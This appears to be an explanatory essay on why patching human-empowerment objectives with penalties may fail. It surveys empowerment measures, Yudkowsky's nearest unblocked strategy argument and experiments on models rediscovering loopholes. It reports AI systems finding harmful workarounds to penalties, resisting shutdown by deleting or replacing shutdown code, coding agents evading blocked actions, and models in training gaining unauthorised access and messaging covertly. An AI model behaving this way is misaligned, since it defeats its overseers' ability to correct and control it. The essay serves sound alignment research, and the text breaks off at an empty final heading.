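# The nearest unblocked strategy argument against patching human-empowerment objectives

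## What a human-empowerment objective is and why penalties get added to it

A human-empowerment objective is a goal that scores an AI system by how much influence a person has over future events. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and AI safety have proposed such objectives since the mid-2010s as an alternative to writing human values into a machine or having it work them out by watching people. An assistant with this goal scores well when its user can do more as a result, whatever the user chooses to do.

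A person can gain influence in ways nobody wanted, for instance at someone else's expense. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty, or patch, that lowers the score of behaviour someone has seen or foreseen to be bad. The nearest unblocked strategy argument against this remedy is that a strong enough AI system will respond to each penalty by switching to the most similar harmful strategy that still scores well and does not trigger the penalty. Judging this argument requires knowing what the objective measures, because that determines which strategies score well.

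### Why reward power instead of guessing goals

The usual way to build an assistant for someone whose wishes are unknown is to have it infer them. In the standard formal setting, the assistance game, a human and a machine work toward a single reward that only the human knows, and the machine estimates the reward from what the human does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that this estimate can go wrong because people may not behave as the machine's model assumes, or because the machine's list of candidate goals may leave out the right one. They describe a simulated helper that moves heavy blocks around a grid for a person. Unsure where the person is heading, it sometimes puts a block on top of the true goal. The person then stops beside the block and waits, and both stay stuck because the waiting gives the helper no new evidence.

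People may also not know their goals, or may change them. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare the alternative, empowering people, to raising a child, in which a good parent equips the child to make decisions that matter rather than prescribing the best outcome. Such an assistant needs to know what its user can do and what would follow, but not what the user wants.

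Another attraction of an empowerment objective is that it favors help that lets people act for themselves. Du and colleagues imagine a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could move the objects or carry the person through. Both get the person to the far end, but only clearing the hallway leaves them in charge of where to go next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from a milder version of the problem, in which a coding assistant suggests a large block of code with one wrong assumption in it, and the programmer accepts it and then spends time repairing it.

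Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, worry that an advanced AI with even slightly wrong values would have reasons to resist shutdown and correction. They propose giving the AI one overriding goal instead of a set of values. That goal is to empower a designated principal, the person or group the AI serves, to guide, correct and control it. The principal should then still be able to fix any mistakes in the design.

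### Influence in bits

A human-empowerment objective needs a number for how much influence someone has. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv supplied one in *Empowerment* (2005), though they didn't have assistants in mind. They wanted a single measure of success for any organism or robot, to replace measures that designers tune case by case. They observed that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all bring more options. Counting the available actions only partly measures those options, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results on different days. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing.

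So they borrowed a tool from the theory of communication and treated an agent's actions as a message sent to its own future. Mutual information measures how much of the message arrives. In words:

information = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the actions are known

The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty that one answer to an even yes-or-no question removes. The result depends on how the agent behaves, since an agent that always does the same thing sends no message at all. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value over every possible way of choosing actions, and that is the definition of empowerment:

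empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; state H steps later)

Here I is mutual information, and H is the horizon, the number of steps into the future that the measure covers. Klyubin and colleagues defined the later state as what the agent's own sensors register, but most later work on assistants uses the state of the environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) describes the quantity as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world.

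Suppose a person can walk into any of four rooms. If they choose each room equally often, an observer who doesn't know the choice faces four equally likely outcomes, which is log2 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning the choice removes all of that uncertainty. No other pattern of choosing reduces uncertainty more, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. An assistant that unlocks four more rooms raises it to log2 8 = 3 bits. The scale is logarithmic, so another bit would take eight more rooms. A second door into a room that is already open adds nothing, and neither does a door too small for the person to get through (Du and colleagues draw a case with one of each). If the person ended up in a random room whatever they chose, their empowerment would be zero, even if they still visited every room.

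Finding the maximum is hard outside toy cases because it means searching over whole sequences of actions. Myers and colleagues therefore drop the maximum and use "effective empowerment", the information a person's actions carry about later states when the person acts as they actually do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, write it as I(actions over the next H steps; state H steps later). Suppose the person in the four-room house goes to the kitchen half the time, the study a quarter of the time, the bedroom a quarter of the time, and never the cellar. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, but their effective empowerment is 1.5 bits. If the assistant unlocks four more rooms that the person has no interest in, empowerment rises to 3 bits and effective empowerment stays at 1.5.

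Myers and colleagues count this as a gain, since an assistant that uses the effective version works toward places the person actually goes. Oddly, though, a person with rigid habits scores close to zero however free they are to break them. Yang and colleagues illustrate the effective version with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and say that the key-holder scores higher even if they never choose to leave. Strictly, that is true of empowerment but not of the effective version, under which an unused key carries no information.

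### From artificial creatures to assistants

Early research on empowerment mostly used it to motivate a single agent acting on its own behalf. Simulated controllers that maximized it learned to balance poles and keep bicycles upright without anyone specifying those tasks. The best-known paper to focus on other people's empowerment instead is Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani object that the laws are written in ordinary language. A robot doesn't understand the word "harm", and even human lawyers disagree about what it means.

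Their replacement consists of three channel capacities. Human empowerment, the capacity from the person's actions to the person's sensors, replaces the law against harm, since an injured or obstructed person can do less. The capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors replaces obedience, since it is high when the robot stays within reach and responds consistently to the person. The robot's own empowerment covers self-preservation. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, so a robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would do this without a specific rule about lasers.

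Salge and Polani offered these measures as secondary guidelines for a robot with a different main task, and said they were not a complete account of ethical behaviour. Later work has relied on them more heavily. Du and colleagues added an estimate of human empowerment to the reward of a copilot in a spacecraft-landing game, while Myers and colleagues trained a kitchen helper in a cooperative cooking game on effective empowerment alone. Ellis and colleagues trained language models to complete the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In small user studies, people landed more often with the copilot and preferred the coding assistant to a baseline. Potham and Harms go furthest and make empowerment of the principal the only top-level goal. A flaw in the measure is a minor problem when empowerment is a small bonus on top of another task, but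 a more serious one when it is the overriding goal, because nothing else in the objective then limits the flaw's effects.

### Why the score attracts penalties

The formula for empowerment includes only a person's actions and the states that follow. It has no term for how the assistant brought about a change, or for anyone else. Suppose the four rooms in the earlier example all open off one corridor. A colleague stands in the corridor half the time, at unpredictable moments, and blocks the person's way. The person now reaches the chosen room only half the time, so their empowerment drops from 2 bits to 1. The assistant can unlock four more rooms off the same corridor, permanently remove the colleague, or do both.

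| What the assistant does | The person's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| Unlocks four more rooms | 1.5 bits |
| Removes the colleague | 2 bits |
| Does both | 3 bits |

Removing the colleague is worth more than the four rooms. An assistant gets the same 2 bits for persuading the colleague to stand somewhere else as for locking the colleague in a cupboard, provided both methods work every time. If asking politely leaves the corridor blocked on one trip in ten, it yields 1.8 bits, less than locking the colleague up.

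The example is artificial, but the feature it depends on is general. Salge and Polani note that an agent maximizing its own empowerment tends to keep away from unpredictable agents, because their unpredictability acts as noise between its actions and their results. When an assistant maximizes a human's empowerment instead, other people are the source of that noise. Yang and colleagues use the term "bystander" for a person whom the assistant affects but whose power is not part of its objective. In their small grid worlds, assistants that maximized the user's effective empowerment sometimes blocked a bystander or left one boxed in, though no more often than assistants that inferred the user's goal.

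The objective also has gaps that don't involve other people. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple deciding to have a child. Parents have fewer options for where to go on holiday, so an assistant that protects the couple's options has a reason to get in the way of something they want. A person can also lose something without the score changing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) repeats an observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan about assistive interfaces that randomly shuffling what each key does leaves the one-step information from the user's commands to the next state unchanged. In the house, this is like swapping the signs on the doors overnight. Each door still leads to a definite room, so the score is still 2 bits, but the person no longer knows which room.

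Faced with a list like this, a designer can look for a different measure. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do so by counting the goals a person could attain. Or the designer can keep the measure and subtract something for each known abuse:

score = U − (λ1·P1 + λ2·P2 + … + λk·Pk)

U is the person's empowerment. Each P measures how much of one unwanted behaviour a course of action contains, and each λ is a weight that sets how many bits to subtract per unit of that behaviour. Several existing proposals have this form or can be rewritten in it. Heitzig and Potham summarize impact measures as penalizing an AI for departures from a baseline. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, which amounts to penalizing the assistant for any empowerment the bystander loses.

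The weights have to be chosen carefully. Let the penalty P be 1 if the assistant removes the colleague and 0 otherwise. A designer who considers only the original four rooms sees that removal raises the score from 1 bit to 2, and might give P a weight of 1.2 bits to be safe. But the assistant can also unlock the other four rooms. Doing both then scores 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 bits, against 1.5 for unlocking alone, so the assistant still removes the colleague. The weight has to exceed 1.5 bits to prevent this. Putting too much weight on one term can also cause problems. When Du and colleagues set the empowerment bonus too high, their copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft from landing.

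Ranking the terms in strict order, as Asimov ranked his laws, avoids setting weights. But Salge and Polani observe that a tiny improvement in the top-ranked term is nearly always available, so the lower terms would never affect what the robot does. They conjecture that over a long enough horizon human empowerment might produce the right trade-offs by itself, since a robot that lets itself be destroyed cannot help anyone later.

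### Strong and weak optimizers

How much any of this matters depends on the optimizer, which is whatever process picks the assistant's actions by their score. An optimizer is stronger when it has a larger option space, meaning all the courses of action it can consider and carry out, and when it more reliably finds the best-scoring ones. Salge and Polani describe two ways of using an empowerment score that differ in how reliably they find the best-scoring actions. A greedy agent computes the empowerment of the state that would follow each action available now, and takes the action that leads to the highest. The other kind computes empowerment for every state of the world, picks the state with the highest, and plans a route there. They call the second method infeasible in general, and most experiments have used something much closer to the first, or have trained an assistant by trial and error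 in a small world.

A strong optimizer has both a large option space and a reliable search. A system that searches perfectly over four moves in a grid is not a strong optimizer, and neither is one that could do almost anything but tries options at random. An assistant that can only unlock doors will never remove the colleague, so a penalty for doing so would have no effect. A system with the same objective that can also send messages, change rotas and issue instructions in the person's name has many ways to clear a corridor.

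## The nearest unblocked strategy argument, premise by premise

When an assistant can clear a corridor in many ways, its designer has many strategies to penalize. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in the mid-2010s that penalizing them one at a time would keep failing. His main statement of the argument is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The article covers penalties in general and uses happiness as its example, so the argument needs some adapting to apply to empowerment.

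### Yudkowsky's statement

Yudkowsky describes a cycle. On round i:

1. The AI has an objective U_i. The highest-scoring option it can carry out is X_i, and people regard X_i as bad.
2. The programmers write a penalty P_i, meant to exclude whatever is bad about X_i, and add it to the objective. The result is a new objective, U_(i+1).
3. The AI's best option under U_(i+1) is X_i*, which looks acceptable.
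4. The AI becomes more capable and its option space grows. Its best option is now X_(i+1), which closely resembles X_i and differs just enough to escape P_i.

The programmers then write P_(i+1), and so on. The penalty works at step 3, and anyone who tests it then will see that. The problem comes from options the AI did not have during the test.

In his example, an AI has the goal of human happiness, defined over states of the brain. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then plans to use cocaine, and later to invent a drug that isn't on their list. They penalize it for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to give people the drugs, and later to pay humans to do it. Once the programmers have blocked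 both plans, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. They penalize that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could make people's brains produce huge amounts of their own opiates.

Yudkowsky assumes favorable conditions for these programmers. They see each plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them change its objective until the end. He concedes that an AI that kept checking new plans with its users and accepting corrections might never do serious damage, though he would not want to rely on that. This matters here because Potham and Harms want the AI's single goal to include the principal's ability to correct it. If their measure captured that ability well, someone could still fix a failed patch, but a poor measure would put the ability itself at risk.

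Yudkowsky calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple fixes just make it reappear elsewhere. In Arbital's *Patch resistance* he traces most cases to two sources. First, human values are complicated, so outcomes nobody intended can maximize a simple stand-in for them, such as smiling or pleasure. Second, some behaviour helps with almost any goal. An AI that will achieve more if it keeps running has a reason to delete its shutdown code. If the programmers penalize the deletion, it can write a program that restarts it after each shutdown. If they penalize running after a shutdown, it can build a second system to carry on its work. Human-empowerment objectives seem open to both problems. Harmful influence is about as hard to define as happiness, and an assistant has a reason to keep running because it can't add to anyone's empowerment once it is switched off.

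### Where the argument does not apply

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions. The AI must be doing some kind of search, so that when one option is blocked, it finds another that serves the same purpose. The search must take place in a rich domain, where nobody can be sure of having described every relevant option similar to a bad one. And the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in that domain.

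Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, so if an AI's objective penalizes playing in the center, a programmer can check that none of the other eight squares is strategically almost the same. Chess has too many positions for a person to pick out every good move, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch its criterion for good play. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a very early chess program that, for some odd reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. Forbidding that move might well lead it to move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

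The exemption for chess covers only logical chess. *Logical game*, an entry on LessWrong, which now hosts Arbital's articles, distinguishes this from real-world chess. In logical chess, the board and two players are the whole universe, and the rules are its physics. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that in real-world chess a player can also bribe the referees, drug the opponent, or switch pieces while the opponent is looking away. A definition of winning that refers only to the final position would count a win by any of these methods.

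The Alignment Forum's *rich domain* ties richness to two human limits. People cannot find all the best strategies, and they cannot easily use the domain's known mechanics to rule events out. By that standard, an assistant that can only unlock doors might be working in a narrow domain, but one that can email the whole office is not.

### The argument for human empowerment

For an AI whose objective is a person's empowerment minus a list of penalties, the premises become:

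1. The system searches for whatever raises the score.
2. Harmful ways of raising it are too many and too varied for a designer to describe.
3. The measure of empowerment does not itself separate wanted from unwanted influence.
4. The system's options go on growing after the designer adds the last penalty.

The conclusion is that the system will eventually find a harmful option that no penalty covers, and take it.

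Without the search premise, a gap in the list of penalties could exist for years without doing harm. An assistant that copied what good human assistants do would rarely stumble on the gap, but a system that searches for a higher score is likely to find and use it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment close to Yudkowsky's cycle. They took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and had a language model write plans for doing well under the original rules. A second model simulated each plan's payoff, and reinforcement learning made the first model more likely to write plans with high payoffs. Each time a loophole worked, a new written rule prohibited it, and plans that broke a rule earned nothing.

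The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The same model, shown a growing list of rules but never retrained, rediscovered 43%. Sampling many plans in one pass, with no rules added along the way, reached 54%, so weaker search also found many loopholes. Payoffs could differ much more, and in a social-media setting the trained model's best score was about 25 times the untrained model's. Plans that obeyed every rule and beat the previous best score earned a bonus, which pushed the model toward new loopholes even though nobody told it to look for them.

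Firm rules alone do not remove the search premise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that rule-like motivations could make an AI safe. He admits that an AI that also has some long-term goals is still a worry, since it could look for the nearest strategy its rules allow.

The variety premise is that there are too many different harmful options for a designer to list. If there were only a few, the designer could list them all and the argument would fail. Yudkowsky compares the problem to defining "poisonous", which is a single idea to a person but covers a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. "Coercive" and "manipulative" are probably similar. A penalty for locking the colleague in a cupboard does not cover getting him transferred, frightening him with a rumor of layoffs, or scheduling fire drills at convenient times.

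Designers can sometimes stay in that easier situation. *RLVP* (2026) describes a way to train AI agents with an explicit penalty as well as a reward for finishing a task, and advises penalizing only specific actions that a program can check for, such as running a destructive command. That suits a software agent with a known set of commands, but it helps less with the colleague, because many innocent-looking emails might bring about a transfer and there is no specific command to penalize. A heavier penalty also doesn't make up for a missing description. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in their scoring by as much as 20, the first loophole took longer to appear, but the model still recovered most of the historical ones. One would expect this if the loopholes mostly avoided triggering those terms.

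Premise 3, that the measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence, explains why penalties are needed. If the measure always ranked wanted influence above unwanted influence, the designer would need no penalties, like the chess programmer. In the happiness story, the measure falls short because happiness is poorly defined. For empowerment, the shortcoming is closer to a design choice, since these objectives deliberately leave out what people want. Each penalty therefore reintroduces some of the value judgment that the designer hoped to avoid.

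Yang and colleagues found that the assistant left a bystander with less influence than a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the experimental condition. They compare this to a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager and treats the rest of the team's lost flexibility as part of the environment. Even with the grid layout held fixed, the rate varied a lot with the assistant's objective, so the failure to account for bystanders is a matter of degree, and a better measure could reduce it.

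If the AI's capability stopped growing, a patient programmer could repeat the first three steps until the best remaining option really was acceptable, and then leave the objective alone. Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that anything people had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher level.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem gets worse as models become more capable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews research on reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the designers did not want. More capable models do this in more sophisticated ways, but studies disagree about whether they do it more often, and one found less of it overall. Yang and colleagues found that more capable assistants did not always take more from bystanders. These findings damage the premise less than it may seem, because the premise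 requires that new harmful options keep appearing, and this can happen without their share of the total growing if the larger option space also contains more harmless options.

The four premises do not quite entail the conclusion. The system will choose a harmful option that no penalty covers only if that option also outscores every harmless one, and the premises do not guarantee this.

There are two reasons to expect the harmful option to win fairly often. First, a search that may use any means can never do worse than one confined to harmless means, and it will usually do better when there are many options. Second, harmless means tend to depend on other people's cooperation, and unreliability lowers their score in bits, as it did for the polite request in the corridor. How often these advantages are enough depends on the scores and penalties.

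### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion is that some patches fail. One missed loophole establishes this, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Rogero reports that when Qwen, the team behind Alibaba's language models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its coding agents tried to get around the block with other commands. A designer can accept that some patches fail and respond by testing more.

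The stronger conclusion that patches will fail again as the system becomes more capable depends on the growth premise. Liu and colleagues extended their training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings. The best scores mostly leveled off early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. The set of actions in the simulation never changed, so the growth came from the model learning to think of new plans.

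Rogero describes a case outside the laboratory simulations. In mid-2026, OpenAI discovered that models in training had been using an internal software system to pass messages and had gained administrator control of it. The company revoked that access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. OpenAI was repairing software rather than adding penalties to an objective, but the new behaviour was still very close to the one it had blocked.

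Yudkowsky points out that people do the same under the law. After lawmakers ban a profitable practice, firms often adopt a similar one that barely complies. American drug-patent law has been patched repeatedly for this reason. Liu and colleagues note that in 2003 Congress limited one way for drugmakers to delay generic competitors, and that in 2013 the Supreme Court allowed antitrust challenges to payments for delay. Bills to stop companies from switching patients to slightly altered products were still pending in 2026. Their trained model found these loopholes in the same order, though they caution that this is only a tendency.

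This second conclusion is already serious for safety, because a patch's success on one system is weak evidence that it will work on that system's successor. The happiness story ends badly because of a single failure that happens after the programmers can no longer edit the AI.

The strongest conclusion, that no finite list of penalties suffices, is literally false for any finite option space, because someone with unlimited time could list every bad option. As Yudkowsky observes, a list with one entry would also suffice if the entry were "anything of low value" and the AI understood it exactly as people do. So the claim has to be about lists of specific behaviours that people could actually write. It then rests on a very strong version of the variety premise, which none of these experiments tests directly, and even a hundred failed patches would not rule out success with the next one.

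The LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's article defines "patch-resistant" relative to the current state of the art, so he is not claiming that patch-resistant problems are unsolvable. Someone can believe that an AI whose goals covered everything people care about would mostly avoid the nearest unblocked strategy problem, and still call the problem patch-resistant if they think nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

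He also gives a case from the history of AI in which the patching ended. Researchers wanted programs to infer a burglary from a ringing alarm, but to withdraw the inference on learning of an earthquake. Those using formal logic kept adding special rules for such exceptions. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities directly, later handled the same cases compactly. The equivalent for human empowerment might be a better measure of it, a list of permitted actions instead of forbidden ones (which Yudkowsky recommends), or restrictions that the AI learns, which Stuart Armstrong's *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses.

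### What "nearest" adds

The nearest unblocked strategy argument is about what replaces an AI's best option once someone has ruled it out. It is easily confused with a related argument about where the best option lies. In LessWrong's *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky argues that most objectives people might write down are maximized at what looks to them like a weird extreme. For example, an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make microscopic ones, because smaller faces leave room for more. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general reason, which is that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

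The two problems can occur together. In Yudkowsky's version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the whole workplace. The programmers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays within the limit and builds other machines that flood the workplace. But a substitute need not be extreme. Having the colleague transferred is milder than locking him in a cupboard, and a safeguard that screened out only extreme plans would probably allow the transfer.

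The original option ranked first because of the result it achieved. Penalizing that option doesn't make the result less valuable, so the next option in the ranking is likely to be another way of getting it. This can happen even if the AI has no hidden attachment to the harm, as Yudkowsky stresses in an earlier draft on LessWrong. "Near" therefore has to mean similar in the effects that earn the score. For example, altering someone's brain looks nothing like injecting them with heroin, but both flood the brain with opiates.

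Yudkowsky never defines this distance, so "nearest" is a loose term. The argument would hold without it, since any harmful substitute is bad enough. With it, the argument also implies that people watching a patched system should look for the old effect produced in a new way. Liu and colleagues saw this in two of their long runs, one on drug patents and one on credit cards, where later plans kept the underlying exploit and adapted to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues blame the patches, many of which described the visible form of an exploit but didn't address its mechanism.

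A patch might hold when the harm and the high score have different sources, because a nearby strategy may then score well without the harm. With heroin, the source is the same, so each close substitute is harmful too. The colleague's imprisonment is only a by-product of keeping a corridor clear. If the assistant could open a second corridor, a penalty for removing people might lead it to do that instead, and nobody would be worse off.

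### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on the article. He agreed that a system built to maximize something, with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, looks "totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He expected reasonable people to explore designs that work, or that fail for subtler reasons. In his view, the argument applies against giving an AI any explicitly defined goal, and penalties are just one example of a poor stand-in for human values.

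Yudkowsky thought that advanced AI systems would either pursue consequences or maximize something over a rich space, and he suggested that this was his real disagreement with Christiano. He took Christiano to think otherwise because of approval-directed agents, Christiano's alternative to goal-directed ones. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Yudkowsky bet that once someone worked out the details, these agents would also turn out to pursue consequences or maximize something over a rich space.

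An approval-directed agent still picks the highest-scoring action. The main change is the measure, because a person can give a low rating to "lock the colleague in a cupboard" without having listed it beforehand, and the empowerment formula cannot. So the proposal answers the premise about blind measures better than the premise about search, and only to the extent that the rater understands what each action will do.

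Christiano's doubt about what people will build has proved only partly right. Empowerment is an explicitly defined quantity, and researchers have already proposed extra terms to correct it. Explicit penalties are also used to train AI agents. In *RLVP*'s experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone learned to do nothing useful. Agents reliably combined high task success with almost no violations only when training kept the reward for finishing the task, credited the right action as well as penalizing the wrong one, and included demonstrations of good behaviour. Penalties can evidently be useful when the bad actions are easy to specify. For cheating more broadly, Rogero reports that penalizing specific patterns during training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

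Christiano called doomed a design in which a powerful AI calculates an explicit score and takes the best option it can find, and none of this quite fits that description. Trained language models behave in ways that earned high scores in training, but it is unclear how far that amounts to maximizing the score. Experiments with empowerment assistants have mostly taken place in small worlds. Christiano may therefore be right that most advanced AI will look quite different from Yudkowsky's example. But that doesn't justify patching a human-empowerment objective, since he and Yudkowsky agree about what would happen if an AI maximized one. They disagree about how much advanced AI will search. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the training process did much of the searching, so a system might satisfy the search premise without working through a list of drugs itself.

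## When a penalty works and when it only moves the problem

Whether a patch leads to a harmful substitute or a harmless one depends on how the remaining options score. Suppose an assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment must choose one of five options, which resemble moves in some of the gridworld experiments with assistants. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Option | User's empowerment | Harmful? |
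|---|---|---|
| Freeze a bystander in place | 6.0 bits | Yes |
| Block the bystander with boxes | 5.8 bits | Yes |
| Talk the bystander into leaving | 5.5 bits | Yes (the assistant lies) |
| Reserve every route for the user | 5.2 bits | Yes |
| Unlock doors | 3.0 bits | No |

With no penalties, the assistant freezes the bystander. The designer subtracts 10 bits for freezing, which lowers its score to −4.0, and the assistant uses the boxes instead. After a penalty for boxes, it talks the bystander into leaving. After a penalty for that, it reserves every route. It unlocks doors only after a fourth penalty. Each of the first three penalties stopped the behaviour the designer meant to stop, and together they lowered the assistant's score by 0.8 bits, but each replacement behaviour was still bad for the bystander.

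Bigger penalties would not have helped. Subtracting 0.3 bits for freezing would have been enough to move the assistant on to boxes, and subtracting a million would have had the same effect. A penalty's size matters only for the options it covers. Freezing needs a penalty of more than 3.0 bits to fall below unlocking doors, and reserving the routes needs more than 2.2, so 10 is enough for any of them. Like the heavier penalties that Liu and colleagues tried, training-time regularization narrowed or slowed their model's exploration without fundamentally changing its objective.

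A set of penalties works if every harmful option ends up scoring below the best harmless one. For options that no penalty covers, and assuming the harmless option incurs no penalty itself, the condition is:

U(uncovered harmful option) < U(best harmless option), for every such option

A designer can meet this condition by penalizing more of the harmful options or by improving the harmless ones. If the assistant could open a second corridor worth 5.3 bits, three penalties would be enough, because reserving the routes would score lower than that corridor even without a penalty. With a harmless option worth 6.1 bits, the designer would need no penalties. The condition also assumes that the assistant always takes the highest-scoring option. Under a softer rule, the assistant would sometimes unlock doors even without penalties.

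### How coverage changes as options multiply

Penalties are less likely to cover every harmful option as the number of harmful options grows. If each one has a 99% chance of being covered, independently of the others, the chance that the penalties cover all n of them is 0.99^n. That is about 0.37 for 100 options and about 0.00004 for 1,000. To have even odds of covering all 1,000, the designer would need a coverage rate of about 99.93% per option.

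These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, because an uncovered option does no harm unless it gets the highest score. The penalties only have to cover the harmful options that outscore the best harmless one. In the five-option example there are four, and the chance of covering all four is 0.96. If only 20 of the 1,000 outscore the best harmless option, the chance is 0.82. A larger set of options also includes more harmless ones. Suppose there are 9,000 harmless options and about 10 harmful ones that escaped every penalty, and neither group tends to score higher. The top-scoring option would then be harmful only about once in 900 cases. So the argument holds only if harmful options have a scoring advantage, for example because locking someone up is more reliable than asking politely.

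The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because one penalty can cover several harmful options. A penalty for anything that restricts a bystander's movement would cover freezing and boxes, and probably reserving the routes as well. Suppose the 1,000 options fall into 10 families, and the designer writes one penalty per family, each with a 99% chance of covering the whole family. The chance of complete coverage is then about 0.90 instead of 0.00004. Whether penalties work therefore depends mostly on whether harmful options fall into families that people can describe.

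When a broad penalty misses, it leaves a whole family of harmful options open at once. An optimizer also looks for the options with the highest scores, so a penalty that covers 99% of harmful options on average could cover a much smaller share of the highest-scoring ones. The movement penalty, for example, removes three harmful options, but the assistant then talks the bystander into leaving, which scores 5.5 bits.

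### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Nobody knows the real coverage rate, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives a result that doesn't depend on it, using assumptions about limited resources. The paper describes the world by L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The person can include only J of the attributes in a robot's objective, with J smaller than L. The robot then raises that objective step by step as far as it can.

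Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the objective. As the system optimizes these two, total utility rises, levels off, and then falls. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable.

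The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing only the attributes the person mentioned is a disaster. Roughly, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Then, for any given level of utility, optimization eventually takes the person below it if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. This holds whichever J attributes the person chose and whatever method the robot uses. Diminishing returns help create these conditions. If each further unit of revenue is worth less than the last, while the well-being it uses up is worth as much as ever, the trade eventually becomes a bad one.

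In patching, the bystander's freedom of movement can be treated as an attribute. Penalizing its loss adds it to the objective and raises J by one. But the theorem holds for every J smaller than L, so an objective that includes 99 of 100 attributes is no safer in the limit than one that includes a single attribute. This is close to the strongest conclusion of the nearest unblocked strategy argument, that a list of penalties is inadequate unless it is complete.

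The result rests on assumptions, some of which are doubtful for empowerment. It assumes that every attribute the objective doesn't mention competes with the ones it does. A colleague standing in the user's corridor competes with the user's freedom of movement, but a stranger in another city may not. The result also assumes that the objective keeps rising with each attribute it mentions. In the corridor example, the user's empowerment reaches its maximum of 3 bits once the user can reliably reach all eight rooms, after which the assistant gains nothing by taking more from anyone. A larger world would raise that maximum, so this protection is weakest for the most capable assistants.

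Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, and the objective correctly values the mentioned ones while the others stay fixed, any gain in the objective is a real gain. They admit that this is hard, because the robot must leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain before the first revision, so the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore also assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it spends on mentioned ones. The person can then mention the J attributes that currently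 matter most, taking into account how much of the limited resources each one uses. Near the current state, any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement. If the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the objective, the person can keep gaining until the J + 1 most important attributes all matter equally. Combining revision with leaving unmentioned attributes alone reaches the best possible state.

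Patching can work well even with an incomplete list if the designer patches quickly and the assistant moves slowly and accepts each change. By contrast, the AI in Yudkowsky's happiness story can eventually refuse changes.

### Later theorems about incomplete objectives

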